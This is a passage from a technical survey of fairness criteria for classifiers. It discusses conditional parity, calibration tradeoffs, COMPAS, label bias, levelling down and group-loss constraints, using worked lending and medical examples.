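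### Conditional demographic parity

Conditional demographic parity requires the model's outputs to have the same distribution in each group among people with the same value of a relevant feature, such as income. It can be used when labels are missing or unreliable. If the feature is the label itself, the criterion becomes equalized odds.

Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, show why it matters with an invented loan process.

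| Income | Approved: men | Approved: women | Share of male applicants | Share of female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The process satisfies demographic parity, yet at every income level men are 20 percentage points more likely to get a loan. Women reach the same overall rate only because more of them have high incomes. If applicants at the same income level are equally qualified, the process appears to discriminate against women, and a repair based only on overall approval rates would change nothing.

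A developer could apply repair separately at each income level, but some levels may contain too few people. Ghassemi and colleagues instead measure the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' outputs at each level and penalise a weighted average of those distances during training. A second version uses a transport distance that matches people only with others at the same level.

On four datasets, these penalties generally gave better trade-offs between accuracy and conditional parity than the alternatives. Repairing the input features in the style of Feldman and colleagues kept accuracy about as high as with no adjustment but did not produce conditional parity. One reason is that the repair also changes income, so decisions can be independent of group given repaired income but still depend on group given actual income. A model that used only the relevant feature satisfied conditional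 parity exactly but made much worse predictions.

Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, aim to remove differences between groups among people with the same education. They design separate data repairs for people with and without a college education, using a small sample in which everyone's race or sex is known, and then apply them to a much larger archive. They deliberately don't correct for the fact that more white people than non-white people in the Adult dataset are well educated, which they call structural unfairness.

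The repair can therefore produce conditional parity while overall positive rates still differ, the reverse of what happens in the loan process. Whoever chooses the feature decides which group differences the criterion allows.

### Calibration and predictive parity

Other criteria compare labels among people who received the same decision or score. Predictive parity requires the people a lender accepts to be equally likely to be qualified in every group. Calibration requires this at each score, so an applicant who scores 0.7 is as likely to repay in group A as in group B.

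Strong demographic parity and calibration cannot both hold when base rates differ. If the two groups have the same distribution of scores, and each score corresponds to the same probability of repayment in both, then averaging over the scores gives both groups the same base rate. The lender's repair therefore breaks calibration. After it, an applicant who scores 0.1 is always qualified in A and never in B.

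Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that when scores are uncalibrated, a decision maker who knows each person's group has a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently by group. A loan officer who did so would undo the repair.

A classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity, but if the base rates differ, it violates equal opportunity. The share of accepted people who are qualified is the base rate times the true positive rate, divided by the positive rate. If this share and the positive rate are the same in both groups, the true positive rates must be inversely proportional to the base rates. For example, when the lender accepts the top 30% of each group, everyone it accepts is qualified, but a qualified person in B is twice as likely to get a loan as one in A.

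Calibration also conflicts with equal treatment of people who have the same label. Kleinberg and colleagues consider scores that are probabilities and set out three conditions:

1. Among people in each group who receive a score v, a share v have a positive label.
2. People with positive labels have the same average score in both groups.
3. People with negative labels have the same average score in both groups.

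They prove that all three hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. A short calculation shows why. Let y be the average score of people with positive labels and x that of people with negative labels. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to

x = (p / (1 − p)) × (1 − y).

Each base rate gives a different straight line through the point x = 0, y = 1, and two such lines meet only at that point, where everyone with a positive label scores 1 and everyone with a negative label scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the three conditions nearly hold, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

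Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a related result for yes-or-no decisions:

false positive rate = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × true positive rate

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a positive decision whose label is positive. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The only useful exception is a tool that makes no false positive decisions.

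Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool that courts use to assess defendants. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that high-risk defendants of both races were about equally likely to reoffend. Chouldechova examined data on 6,150 defendants, in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Both claims were right. Because the two groups reoffended at different rates, some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable if high-risk defendants of both races were equally likely to reoffend. For example, if 60% of high-risk defendants in each group reoffend and 65% of reoffenders in each group are rated high-risk, the false positive rate must be 45% for Black defendants and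 28% for white ones.

Accuracy parity is easier to combine with the other criteria. The repaired lender satisfies both accuracy parity and demographic parity, and Zhao and colleagues cite COMPAS as a tool that satisfies both accuracy parity and predictive parity.

### Controlling several criteria at once

Exact combinations may be impossible, but approximate ones often aren't. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, let a developer set a tolerance for each criterion and look for the most accurate decisions that meet them all. Their method has three steps:

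1. Find every pair of true and false positive rates that the trained model can reach in each group, including by randomising between thresholds.
2. Choose one pair per group so that the criteria hold within the tolerances and the loss is as small as possible. Most of the criteria are linear in the two rates, which makes this a standard linear programme. Predictive parity is a ratio, so the method tries a grid of target values for it.
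3. Produce the chosen rates by combining thresholds with random changes to a few decisions.

Their experiments also test an existing method that targets only demographic parity. On COMPAS, the unadjusted model was 68% accurate, with gaps of 28 points in positive rates, 27 in true positive rates and 19 in false positive rates. The parity method cut these gaps to 6, 4 and 3 points and lowered accuracy to 67%. This fits the formula at the start of the section, since the base rates on COMPAS are about 13 points apart and the predictions are weak, so parity and equalized odds can both nearly hold.

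Predictive parity worsened, however, with the gap in the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend growing from 7 points to 15. Jiang and Dobriban then required demographic parity, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and predictive parity, each within 5 points. On COMPAS their method came close on all four, but accuracy fell to 61%. On a larger census income dataset with five groups, accuracy fell from 79% to 69%. An idealised version that used the test labels to make its decisions reached only 62% and 69%, so the criteria account for nearly all the loss.

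The disparities also shifted to the false omission rate, the share of people with a negative decision whose label is positive. The largest gap in this rate between groups grew from 3 points to 15 on COMPAS and from 8 to 23 on the census data. When Jiang and Dobriban instead asked for equal false omission rates, predictive parity and equal opportunity on the census data, each within 10 points, accuracy dropped to 57% and the gap in false positive rates between groups rose from 9 points to 57.

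### Equal opportunity does not limit group loss

Equal opportunity uses the labels, but it can still leave a group's loss high or raise it. This is partly because a lender can satisfy it by lowering the better-off group's true positive rate. If the original lender cut its acceptances in A to the top 300, all of them qualified, both groups' true positive rates would be 50%. A's error rate would double from 15% to 30%, and nothing would change for B. This policy would also satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity, since the lender would accept no unqualified people from either group.

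The other reason is that equal opportunity places no condition on false positives. The lender could leave A as it was and accept everyone in B. Both true positive rates would be 100%, and B's error rate would be 70%.

A lender that minimises its total loss can end up refusing everyone in B or accepting them all. Suppose the groups are the same size, and the scores rank applicants perfectly in A but carry no information in B. Without a fairness constraint, the lender makes the fewest errors by accepting the 600 qualified people in A and refusing everyone in B, which gives error rates of 0% in A and 30% in B. Under equal opportunity, it makes the fewest errors by accepting everyone in B, which raises B's error rate to 70%.

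Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in such outcomes because poor predictions then hurt the lender, which can pay for better data, instead of the qualified people in B, who can't. They note that a lender under equal opportunity treats poorly predicted groups better than well predicted ones, which gives it a reason to improve its predictions.

That argument holds only if the lender keeps lending. If a bad loan costs five times as much as a missed good one, accepting applicants from B at random loses money. The cheapest way to satisfy equal opportunity in this example is then to refuse everyone in both groups. B's loss stays at 0.3 per applicant, while A's rises from 0 to 0.6 because its 600 qualified applicants no longer get loans.

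## When are equal positive rates the right target?

So far, we have used the lender's records to identify its errors. Now suppose the records are wrong. The qualified people in each group are actually the 450 with the highest scores. The records show 600 qualified people in A and 300 in B because they mark 150 unqualified people in A as qualified and 150 qualified people in B as unqualified.

| Decisions | Accepted in A and B | Error in each group, against the records | Error in each group, against the truth |
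|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 750 and 150 | 15% | 30% |
| Decisions that match every record | 600 and 300 | 0% | 15% |
| Total repair | 450 and 450 | 15% | 0% |

Total repair, which seemed no better than the original scores, now makes no mistakes, while a predictor that reproduces every record makes mistakes on 15% of each group. Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on the groups' errors still holds, but it limits only how closely decisions under parity can agree with the records, and a good lender would disagree with the records here.

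### Are the recorded differences real?

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision maker cares about (the construct space) from the data that stand in for them (the observed space). A college might want applicants with grit but have only their answers to a survey about grit. Since nobody can observe the construct space, any claim that a model treats people fairly needs an assumption about how the two spaces are related.

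Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions. Under "what you see is what you get", the data reflect the true qualities almost exactly. Under "we're all equal", the groups have the same true qualities for the task, so any difference in the data comes from measurement. They can't both be true when the recorded labels differ between groups, as *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out. The lender's records alone do not show which is right, because 600 and 300 are consistent with either.

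Disputes about fairness criteria are often disputes about this assumption. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) makes this point about the apparent conflict between treating similar individuals alike and equalising groups. Someone who thinks members of one group find it harder to get a given score can build that belief into either the measure of similarity between individuals or a group constraint. Someone who trusts the scores can leave the adjustment out of both.

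Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, link each assumption to a criterion. They say that a model amplifies disparity if the gap between the groups' positive rates is larger than the gap in their true quality. They count an assumption as supporting a criterion if, under that assumption, every model that meets the criterion avoids amplification and a perfect model meets the criterion. By this test, "we're all equal" supports demographic parity, and "what you see is what you get" supports equalized odds.

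They also work out what happens when the assumption is false. If the records are biased, a model can satisfy equalized odds and still amplify disparity. For example, the predictor that matches every record has a 30-point gap in positive rates even though the groups do not differ in true qualification. If the gap in qualification is real, parity limits accuracy, because Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on error then applies to errors measured against true qualification as well as against the records. Predictive parity does badly under both assumptions, because a model can satisfy it with almost any gap in positive rates.

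If the groups are equally qualified, that supports equal positive rates but doesn't determine what the common rate should be. Suppose A's records correctly show 600 qualified people, and B also has 600, half of whom the records missed. Total repair still accepts 450 people from each group, because it uses only the scores. It satisfies parity but refuses 150 qualified people in each group.

Yeom and Tschantz think that neither extreme is likely in practice, so they introduce a number α, the share of the recorded gap that is real, and test whether the gap in positive rates is at most α times the recorded gap. If half of the lender's 30-point gap is real, 525 people in A and 375 in B might be qualified, and the test allows a gap of 15 points. Total repair would misclassify 7.5% of each group, and so would the predictor that matches the records. In this example, parity therefore makes fewer errors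 than matching the records only if label bias accounts for more than half of the recorded gap. Partial repair with λ = 0.75, which accepts 52.5% of A and 37.5% of B, would make no errors.

Setting α too low reduces accuracy, and setting it too high lets a model amplify disparity. The framework cannot determine the right value, so a developer has to look for evidence about the labels.

### Criteria that carry over the bias in the labels

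In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, a paper on EU non-discrimination law, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell object to criteria that take the labels as given. They call a criterion bias-preserving if a classifier that copied every label would always satisfy it. Of 20 criteria in a 2018 review, 13 are bias-preserving, including equal opportunity, equalized odds, accuracy parity and calibration. Demographic parity and conditional demographic parity are bias-transforming, because a classifier that copied every label could fail them.

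Wachter and colleagues' main example is the algorithm that England's exam regulator used in 2020, when the pandemic stopped students from sitting their A-levels. It based predicted grades on each school's past results, so strong students at schools with weak results received lower grades than they deserved. The algorithm had worked as designed if judged by how well it reproduced the past. Wachter and colleagues argue that a developer who chooses a bias-preserving criterion also treats past outcomes as a neutral baseline, and should justify that choice.

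They also point out that a bank can check demographic parity on this week's applicants, but can check equalized odds only on people whose outcomes it knows. It never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it lends to some of them anyway.

The term "bias-preserving" can mislead, because it describes what one imaginary classifier would do, and many other classifiers satisfy the same criterion. Equal opportunity is bias-preserving by this definition, yet under some kinds of label bias, enforcing it leads a model trained on biased labels to the right decisions. A bias-transforming criterion isn't necessarily a good one either. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that blindly enforcing parity in lending could give loans to people who can't repay them, push more members of a disadvantaged group into bankruptcy and increase inequality.

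### Recovering good decisions from bad records

Blum and Stangl (2020), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, ask what a fairness constraint can do for a developer who cares only about accuracy. The developer trains a classifier to make as few errors as possible on biased records, subject to the constraint. The constraint succeeds if the result is the classifier that would be best on the true labels. Their answer depends on several assumptions:

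- The best classifier accepts the same share of both groups and is wrong about the same share δ of each, with its errors falling at random. The groups' true base rates are therefore equal.
- A's records are accurate.
- B's records can go wrong in two ways. Some people are missing, with qualified people staying in the data with probability β₊ and unqualified people with probability β₋. Then a share ν of the remaining positive labels turns negative. Both happen at random, whatever the person's other features.
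- The developer has unlimited data, and the classifier can use group membership.

Suppose the groups are equal in size, the best classifier is wrong about 10% of people, nobody is missing from the records, and half of B's positive labels have been flipped to negative. Among the people in B whom the best classifier would accept, 90% are qualified but only 45% have a positive label. Because that is less than half, a model trained to match the records rejects everyone in B.

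Equal opportunity prevents this. Refusing everyone in B would mean refusing everyone in A too, which would cause far more errors on the records. The best classifier also remains available, because the positive labels left in B are a random sample of B's qualified people, so the share of them it accepts doesn't change. Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r[(1 − δ)β₊(1 − 2ν) − δβ₋] > 0 and

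(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r[(1 − δ)β₋ − δβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0,

where r is B's share of the population. The first inequality makes refusing everyone a worse choice than the best classifier, and the second does the same for accepting everyone. If B is at most a quarter of the population and δ is below one third, both hold however severe the bias is, because A is then large enough to keep the model on course.

Demographic parity is a less reliable target when people are missing from the data. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 500 of them qualified, but half of B's qualified people are missing from the records. The data then contain 750 people from B, 250 of them qualified. A perfect classifier would accept half of A and a third of B in these data, violating parity. The most accurate classifier that satisfies parity accepts half of each group, which in B means 250 qualified and 125 unqualified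 people. Applied to all of B, it would accept 625 people, 125 of them wrongly.

Label errors alone are different, because they leave everyone in the data. The best classifier still accepts the same share of each group, and parity allows it. Blum and Stangl write that parity has similar limitations under label errors as with missing people, but Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive an exact condition for parity which, when labels are the only problem, reduces to the one for equal opportunity:

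(1 − δ)(1 − rν) > ½.

The left side is the share of positive labels among people the best classifier would accept, averaged over both groups. In the example it is 0.9 × 0.75 = 67.5%, so a model trained under parity accepts the right people in both groups. Sharma and Deshpande's condition also covers people missing from the data, but in that case it conflicts with the count above. The condition is always met when labels are perfectly predictable and label errors are few, even though the best classifier violates parity on the data.

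| Constraint or correction | Qualified people missing from B | B's positive labels turned negative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers, on conditions | Recovers, on conditions | Recovers, on conditions |
| Equalized odds | Recovers, on conditions | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting B's positive labels | Recovers | Recovers | Fails |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Recovers, on conditions | Fails |

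Equalized odds fails under label errors because accepting a qualified person in B who is mislabelled as unqualified counts as a false positive. Even a classifier that is perfect in both groups therefore appears to accept unqualified people in B. Reweighting increases the weight of B's positive labels until their share matches A's, which works only if the groups' true base rates are equal. It also fails when two distortions cancel out in the base rate. For example, if half of B's positive labels turn negative and two thirds of its unqualified people are missing from the data, a true base rate of 25% still appears as 25%, so reweighting changes nothing. Calibration can be worse than no constraint because it can amplify the effect of missing people.

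Sharma and Deshpande extend the equal-opportunity result to label noise that varies from person to person, to any data distribution if the classifier may abstain on uncertain cases, and to any class of models whose best member is fair and stable under small distortions of the data. They still assume that bias occurs at random within B, and they caution that such models of bias are too simple to represent real historical bias.

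The lender example shows how much that assumption matters. Its label errors fall on borderline applicants and go in both directions. The correct decisions accept 450 people from each group. Measured against the records, however, their true positive rates are 75% in A and 100% in B, so they violate equal opportunity. A predictor that copies the records satisfies it. Parity is the better constraint when labels are wrong in this way, but equal opportunity is better when qualified people are missing at random.

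Neither helps if the bias has changed the ranking within a group. Sharma and Deshpande show that in the bias models they consider, distorted labels keep people in the same order within their group, so the right threshold can still select the right people. But if a hiring manager marked down only the members of B who had taken a career break, the order would change, and no threshold on the resulting scores would correct it.

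### Estimating label bias

The choice of criterion therefore depends on how wrong the labels are, which few developers know. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) observes that existing corrections require true labels or a known bias, but label bias mostly arises where true labels are expensive or impossible to get. The paper studies medical-style outlining tasks, in which a model marks the borders of an object in an image, and proposes metrics that detect whether the training outlines err in a consistent direction for one group.

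*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2020) assumes that unbiased labels exist, but that someone trying to record them accurately introduced bias. It shows that reweighting the training data can correct this bias without access to the true labels. But the correction is only as good as the assumption about the form of the bias, and the image-segmentation paper lists the method among those that need a known bias.

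A tempting shortcut is to read the label bias off the model's own behaviour. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) explains why this can fail. The paper compares a model's scores for applicants whose features present them as male and as female. If the errors in the labels depend only on group, the gap between the scores is

baseline gap + (average label error for men − average label error for women) × (how much more the features suggest a man in the male version).

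A model's gap is a poor measure of label bias. Suppose biased labels favour men by 20 points, and the male version of an application looks 50 points more likely to come from a man than the female version. The model then inherits 10 points of the bias. If the features revealed nothing about gender, it would inherit none, but the labels would be just as wrong. A model can also have a gap when it learns from the true labels (the baseline gap).

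Checking some of the labels by hand is more direct. *GFLC* (2025), a paper on correcting labels, describes having a clinician review the charts of a small subset of patients. For the lender, an audit could be cheap if someone could establish who was truly qualified. The records mark 700 people in B as unqualified, but 150 of them (21%) are qualified. An auditor who checked a random 100 of the 700 would expect to find about 21 errors. From that, the lender would estimate B's true base rate at about 45%, give or take 6 points, which would rule out the recorded 30%.

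In lending, though, there may be nothing to check, because people who never had a loan have no repayment record. The lender can still compute positive rates, but measuring accuracy requires the missing outcomes. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what can be learned about the best available combinations of fairness and accuracy when outcomes are visible for only some people.

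The other response is to collect the missing data. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) describes a firm that admits some people below its threshold, observes how they do and updates its estimates for each group over time. But some of these people fail, and if the decision is a loan, they may be worse off than if the firm had refused them.

### When the gap is real but unjust

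Even perfect records would not settle whether equal positive rates are the right target. Suppose only 300 people in B can repay, because their schools were worse or employers paid their parents less. Even if the records show this accurately, the difference between the groups may still be unacceptable. Friedler and colleagues' two assumptions don't quite fit this case, because the records are accurate and the groups are not equal at the time of the decision.

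Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) argue in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* that knowing whether a group difference is unjust is not enough to decide whether to enforce parity. They give two counterexamples to the rule that parity is morally required exactly when group differences come from unjust social conditions or faulty measurement.

In the lender example, an unjust cause for the gap doesn't seem to be enough to justify parity. Parity gives 150 people in B loans they can't repay, and if their position is the result of injustice, a default seems a poor way to make up for it. Parity might be justified for a college that offered places on the same terms, because teaching can supply part of what past injustice withheld. The right target depends on what the positive decision does for the person who receives it, as well as where the gap came from.

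### Do equal rates help the group they favour?

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, describe three ways in which decisions can satisfy parity and still be plainly unfair to individuals:

- **Reduced utility.** An organisation looking for talent selects people who studied economics. In one group the most talented people study something else, so it picks the wrong members of that group, even though the rates match.
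- **Self-fulfilling prophecy.** A decision maker deliberately picks unqualified members of a group, then points to their failures to justify rejecting the group later.
- **Subset targeting.** Parity for a whole group doesn't guarantee it for parts of the group. An advertiser can show an advert to equal shares of two groups but choose interested people in one and uninterested people in the other. The people who click will then come almost entirely from one group.

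*Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) defends parity against some of these objections. It treats self-fulfilling prophecy as the result of random, careless or malicious selection, and argues that maximising utility under parity removes much of the problem. For example, a lender could accept the best-ranked 45% of each group rather than picking people at random. But this defence assumes a ranking that works equally well in both groups, which the organisation in the economics example doesn't have, and a decision maker who is trying to select well. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends parity where labels are untrustworthy, but notes that parity is particularly easy to game.

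Self-fulfilling prophecies can also affect fairness targets other than parity. *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021) gives an example in which detention makes some prisoners reoffend. If a classifier detains more of these people in the minority than in the majority, it causes more of the minority to reoffend. Those who reoffend are no longer counted as deserving release, so the classifier satisfies equal opportunity.

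In all these cases someone picks the wrong people. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu et al., 2018) shows that parity can hurt a group even when the lender picks the group members most likely to repay. In its model, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after a default, and the paper examines how a lending policy changes the group's average score.

In the running lender example, suppose a repaid loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and a default subtracts 150. The table shows the average score change across all 1,000 people in B, depending on how many of them can repay.

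| Loans to B | 300 can repay | 450 can repay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (original scores) | +7.5 | +7.5 |
| 300 (matching the records) | +15 | +15 |
| 450 (total repair) | −7.5 | +22.5 |
| 600 (top 60% of each group) | −30 | 0 |

If the records are right, parity leaves B worse off than the original policy, even though that policy gave B far fewer loans. If the records missed 150 people, parity does more for B than any other policy. The two columns differ only in label bias, so a lender that doesn't know the size of that bias can't tell whether parity will help.

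Liu and colleagues instead propose choosing the lending rate that raises the group's average score the most. With these numbers, a loan helps on average if the chance of repayment is above 75%. A bank that breaks even only at 82%, like the one in Hardt and colleagues' credit-score example, turns away people whose chance of repayment is between 75% and 82%, though loans would help them on average. Lending to them would reduce the bank's profit but help the group, and the bank would still avoid loans that hurt borrowers on average.

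The model assumes that a refusal has no effect on average, so the harm of a denied opportunity appears only as a growing difference between groups. A credit score is also a narrow measure of how someone's life is going. And the lender must know in advance how much each outcome changes the score. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) instead uses data on the observed effects of earlier decisions. The data could include a richer measure, such as borrowers' savings rates, if someone has recorded it.

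Where a positive decision is worth the same to everyone, this problem goes away. Let w₁ be the value of a positive decision to the person who gets it, and w₀ the value of a negative one, whatever the label. If the positive rate in a group is q, the group's average benefit is

w₁q + w₀(1 − q),

so the groups benefit equally exactly when their positive rates are equal. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proves a version of this for conditional demographic parity, which follows from equal benefit among people who share a relevant feature. An invitation to interview or a place in a lottery for a free service comes close to meeting the condition, since an unqualified person gains roughly as much from it as a qualified one. A loan doesn't, because a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than one who never borrowed.

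## Should fairness mean equal groups or a limit on the worst group's loss?

Suppose the lender makes no mistakes, accepting the 600 qualified people in A and the 300 in B, but then has to equalise its positive rates. It could do this by rejecting 300 of the qualified people in A. Both positive rates would then be 30%, but A's error rate would rise from 0% to 30% and nobody in B would gain anything. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making some people worse off and no one better off.

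Total repair would instead accept 45% of each group, and whether that counts as levelling down depends on the measure. It does if we measure prediction loss, because both groups' error rates rise from 0% to 15%. Squared loss also rises in both groups whenever repair starts from the best possible predictions. If we count loans, the repair is redistribution, because 150 people in B gain one and 150 in A lose one. But if the 150 new borrowers in B default and end up worse off, both groups lose.

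Binns asks in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) whether fairness should give everyone an equal chance of a benefit or minimise harm to the least advantaged. Parity is a version of the first goal, and limiting the worst group's loss is a version of the second.

### How gaps close without helping anyone

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023; journal version in the Michigan Technology Law Review, 2024) that levelling down is a common result of standard fairness methods. One of their examples is a system that predicts lung cancer less well for some patients than for others. With invented numbers, suppose 100 people in each of two groups have cancer, and the system finds 90 of them in one group and 60 in the other. A developer can equalise the true positive rates by making the system miss 30 more cancers in the better-served group, but this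 doesn't help patients in the other group.

A constraint on a gap allows levelling down because raising the low rate and lowering the high one both satisfy it. A developer can always make good predictions worse, but may lack the data needed to improve bad ones. Mittelstadt and colleagues also found levelling down when they tested methods from two open-source toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. They present the results mainly as plots, so the size of the effect is hard to quantify.

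They instead propose minimum rate constraints, which require a chosen rate, such as the true positive rate, to reach a fixed level in every group. With a minimum of 80%, the developer has to find 20 more cancers in the worse-served group and has no reason to change the other group's rate.

If the system can't rank patients any better, it can find those 20 cancers only by flagging more healthy people for further tests. A system that flagged everybody would meet any minimum true positive rate, so the developer needs a second minimum, such as one on the share of flagged patients who have cancer. It may be impossible to meet both.

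Mittelstadt and colleagues allow that levelling down may sometimes be justified. Unequal treatment can stigmatise people or express unequal concern for them, and removing it might be worth some loss of performance. But they criticise fairness researchers for not doing the measurement and analysis that would show when it is worth it.

### Is there any reason to level down?

Thomsen argues in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* that there is no moral reason to pursue parity for its own sake. Thomsen's example is a hospital whose software classifies tumours as malignant or benign. Malignant tumours kill if untreated, and the treatment has severe side effects, so either kind of misdiagnosis harms the patient.

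In one version of the case, half of the majority's tumours are malignant, compared with a fifth of the minority's. Perfectly accurate software would violate demographic parity, so the hospital could achieve parity only by misdiagnosing people. Zhao and Gordon's lower bound implies that, with 1,000 patients in each group, at least 300 in total would get the wrong diagnosis.

Thomsen applies the same test to accuracy parity. The software is right about 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients, and the hospital can't improve the 95%. To equalise the rates, the hospital would have to misdiagnose another 4 in every 100 majority patients, with no benefit to the minority.

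In the last case, the fairness target is an equal ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. The software's ratio is higher for the majority than for the minority, and an untreated malignant tumour kills only majority patients. The hospital could equalise the ratios by giving majority patients fewer false positives and more false negatives, but more of them would then die and minority patients would gain nothing.

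Some egalitarians accept that levelling down makes things better in one respect, because the result is more equal, even if it is worse overall. Thomsen replies that these egalitarians care about how well people's whole lives go, and that a diagnosis rate is a poor measure of that. Under parity, a loss to a disadvantaged group is also just as good a way to close a gap as a loss to a privileged one, which an egalitarian would reject.

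Defenders of parity can also reply by distinguishing two kinds of egalitarianism. Telic egalitarians think that inequality is bad in itself, so they seem committed to saying that levelling down makes things better in some respect. Deontic egalitarians think that inequality is objectionable when it results from wrongful treatment. They can say that the hospital owes its patients equal concern without saying that the world improves when the software gets worse.

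This reply explains why a group might have a complaint about worse predictions, but it doesn't fully answer Thomsen's objection, which is about reasons for action. If the hospital has a duty to treat the groups equally but can't improve the minority's diagnoses, the duty seems to give it some reason to worsen the majority's. A deontic egalitarian has to accept that implication or describe the duty differently, perhaps as a duty to put equal effort into both groups. A duty of equal effort is more plausible, but a developer could fulfil it and still have unequal error rates.

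Sune Holm (2022) offers a further defence, that criteria such as equal error rates apply the philosopher John Broome's principle of fairness. Castro and Loi object in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that Broome's principle concerns individuals' chances, which the criteria don't equalise. If the lender accepts the 300 best-scoring people in A and 150 in B, the true positive rate is 50% in both groups, but half of the qualified people in each group are certain to get a loan and the other half are certain not to.

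### Harm instead of unequal rates

Thomsen claims that indirect algorithmic discrimination is morally bad when, and because, it causes harm. Discrimination is indirect when software uses something correlated with group membership, as height is with gender, rather than group membership itself. Thomsen leaves open whether other things can also make such discrimination bad.

Who is harmed depends on the decision. In the hospital, wrong diagnoses harm patients, so patients want accuracy. In a parole system, a prisoner labelled high-risk is worse off whether or not the label is correct, so prisoners would prefer errors that understate their risk. Thomsen uses this difference to explain why accuracy parity seems to matter in some settings and the balance between kinds of error in others.

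It also matters whether anyone could have avoided the errors. If the hospital could retrain its software to serve the minority better without serving the majority worse, the extra errors harm the minority. If the hospital could not reduce them, Thomsen holds that the unequal treatment causes no harm of this kind. That conclusion depends on which options count as available. Thomsen's example of an unavoidable error is one caused by limited training data, but a hospital can often collect more data.

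A university with exactly 100 places is a harder case. Retraining its admissions software changes which applicants get in but not how many are rejected, so it is unclear how the software's treatment of a group could add to the total harm. Thomsen answers that the same rejection hurts some people more than others, often because of past discrimination. Unequal treatment can also cause stigma and mistrust across a whole group, including people who never applied.

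The harm-based view can therefore support some movement toward parity, as long as the reduction in stigma and similar harms outweighs the harm from lost accuracy. Developers would need estimates of both, and Thomsen expects that in many situations they won't have them.

### Bounded group loss

Developers usually work with a loss function, and if it reflects harm reasonably well they can constrain it directly. Agarwal and colleagues define bounded group loss by the condition

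E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | G = g] ≤ ζ, for every group g,

where f(X) is the prediction and ζ is the largest acceptable loss. Among the models that satisfy the condition, the developer wants the one with the smallest overall loss. The cap can also differ between groups.

Their algorithm turns this into a series of ordinary training problems with weighted records. It works like a game between a learner, which tries to minimize loss, and a regulator, which increases the penalty for exceeding a cap.

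1. Give each group a penalty λ_g, with the same starting value for all.
2. Train a model in which each record from group g has weight 1/n + λ_g/n_g, where n is the total number of records and n_g is the number from that group.
3. Measure each group's loss. Raise the penalties of groups above the cap relative to those of groups below it.
4. Repeat, and average the models by choosing one of them at random for each prediction. Stop when neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing its choice.
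5. Check the caps. If the averaged model breaks them, report that no model of this type can meet them.

The last step is useful because a developer can always satisfy parity with a constant score, but a cap on loss may be impossible to meet. Agarwal and colleagues interpret a failure as a sign that the developer needs more data on the group that misses the cap, or features that predict its labels better. With enough data, the method's overall loss approaches the lowest possible under the caps, and any remaining violation in a group shrinks as that group's sample grows. Their experiments cover only statistical parity, so they don't show how well the method works with loss caps in practice.

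### Minimax group fairness

A developer may not know which cap is realistic. Minimax group fairness looks for the lowest cap that every group can meet:

minimise over models h: max_g ε_g(h),

where ε_g(h) is the loss of group g. Martinez and colleagues proposed it for classification in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020). They also wanted the chosen model to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no group's loss can fall without another's rising. Their algorithm needs knowledge of the distributions that the data come from, and they did not prove that it converges.

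Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, supplied an algorithm with a proof:

1. Give each group a weight equal to its share of the data.
2. Train a model to minimise the weighted sum of the group losses.
3. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × its loss), where η sets the step size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, and make each prediction with one of the T models, picked at random.

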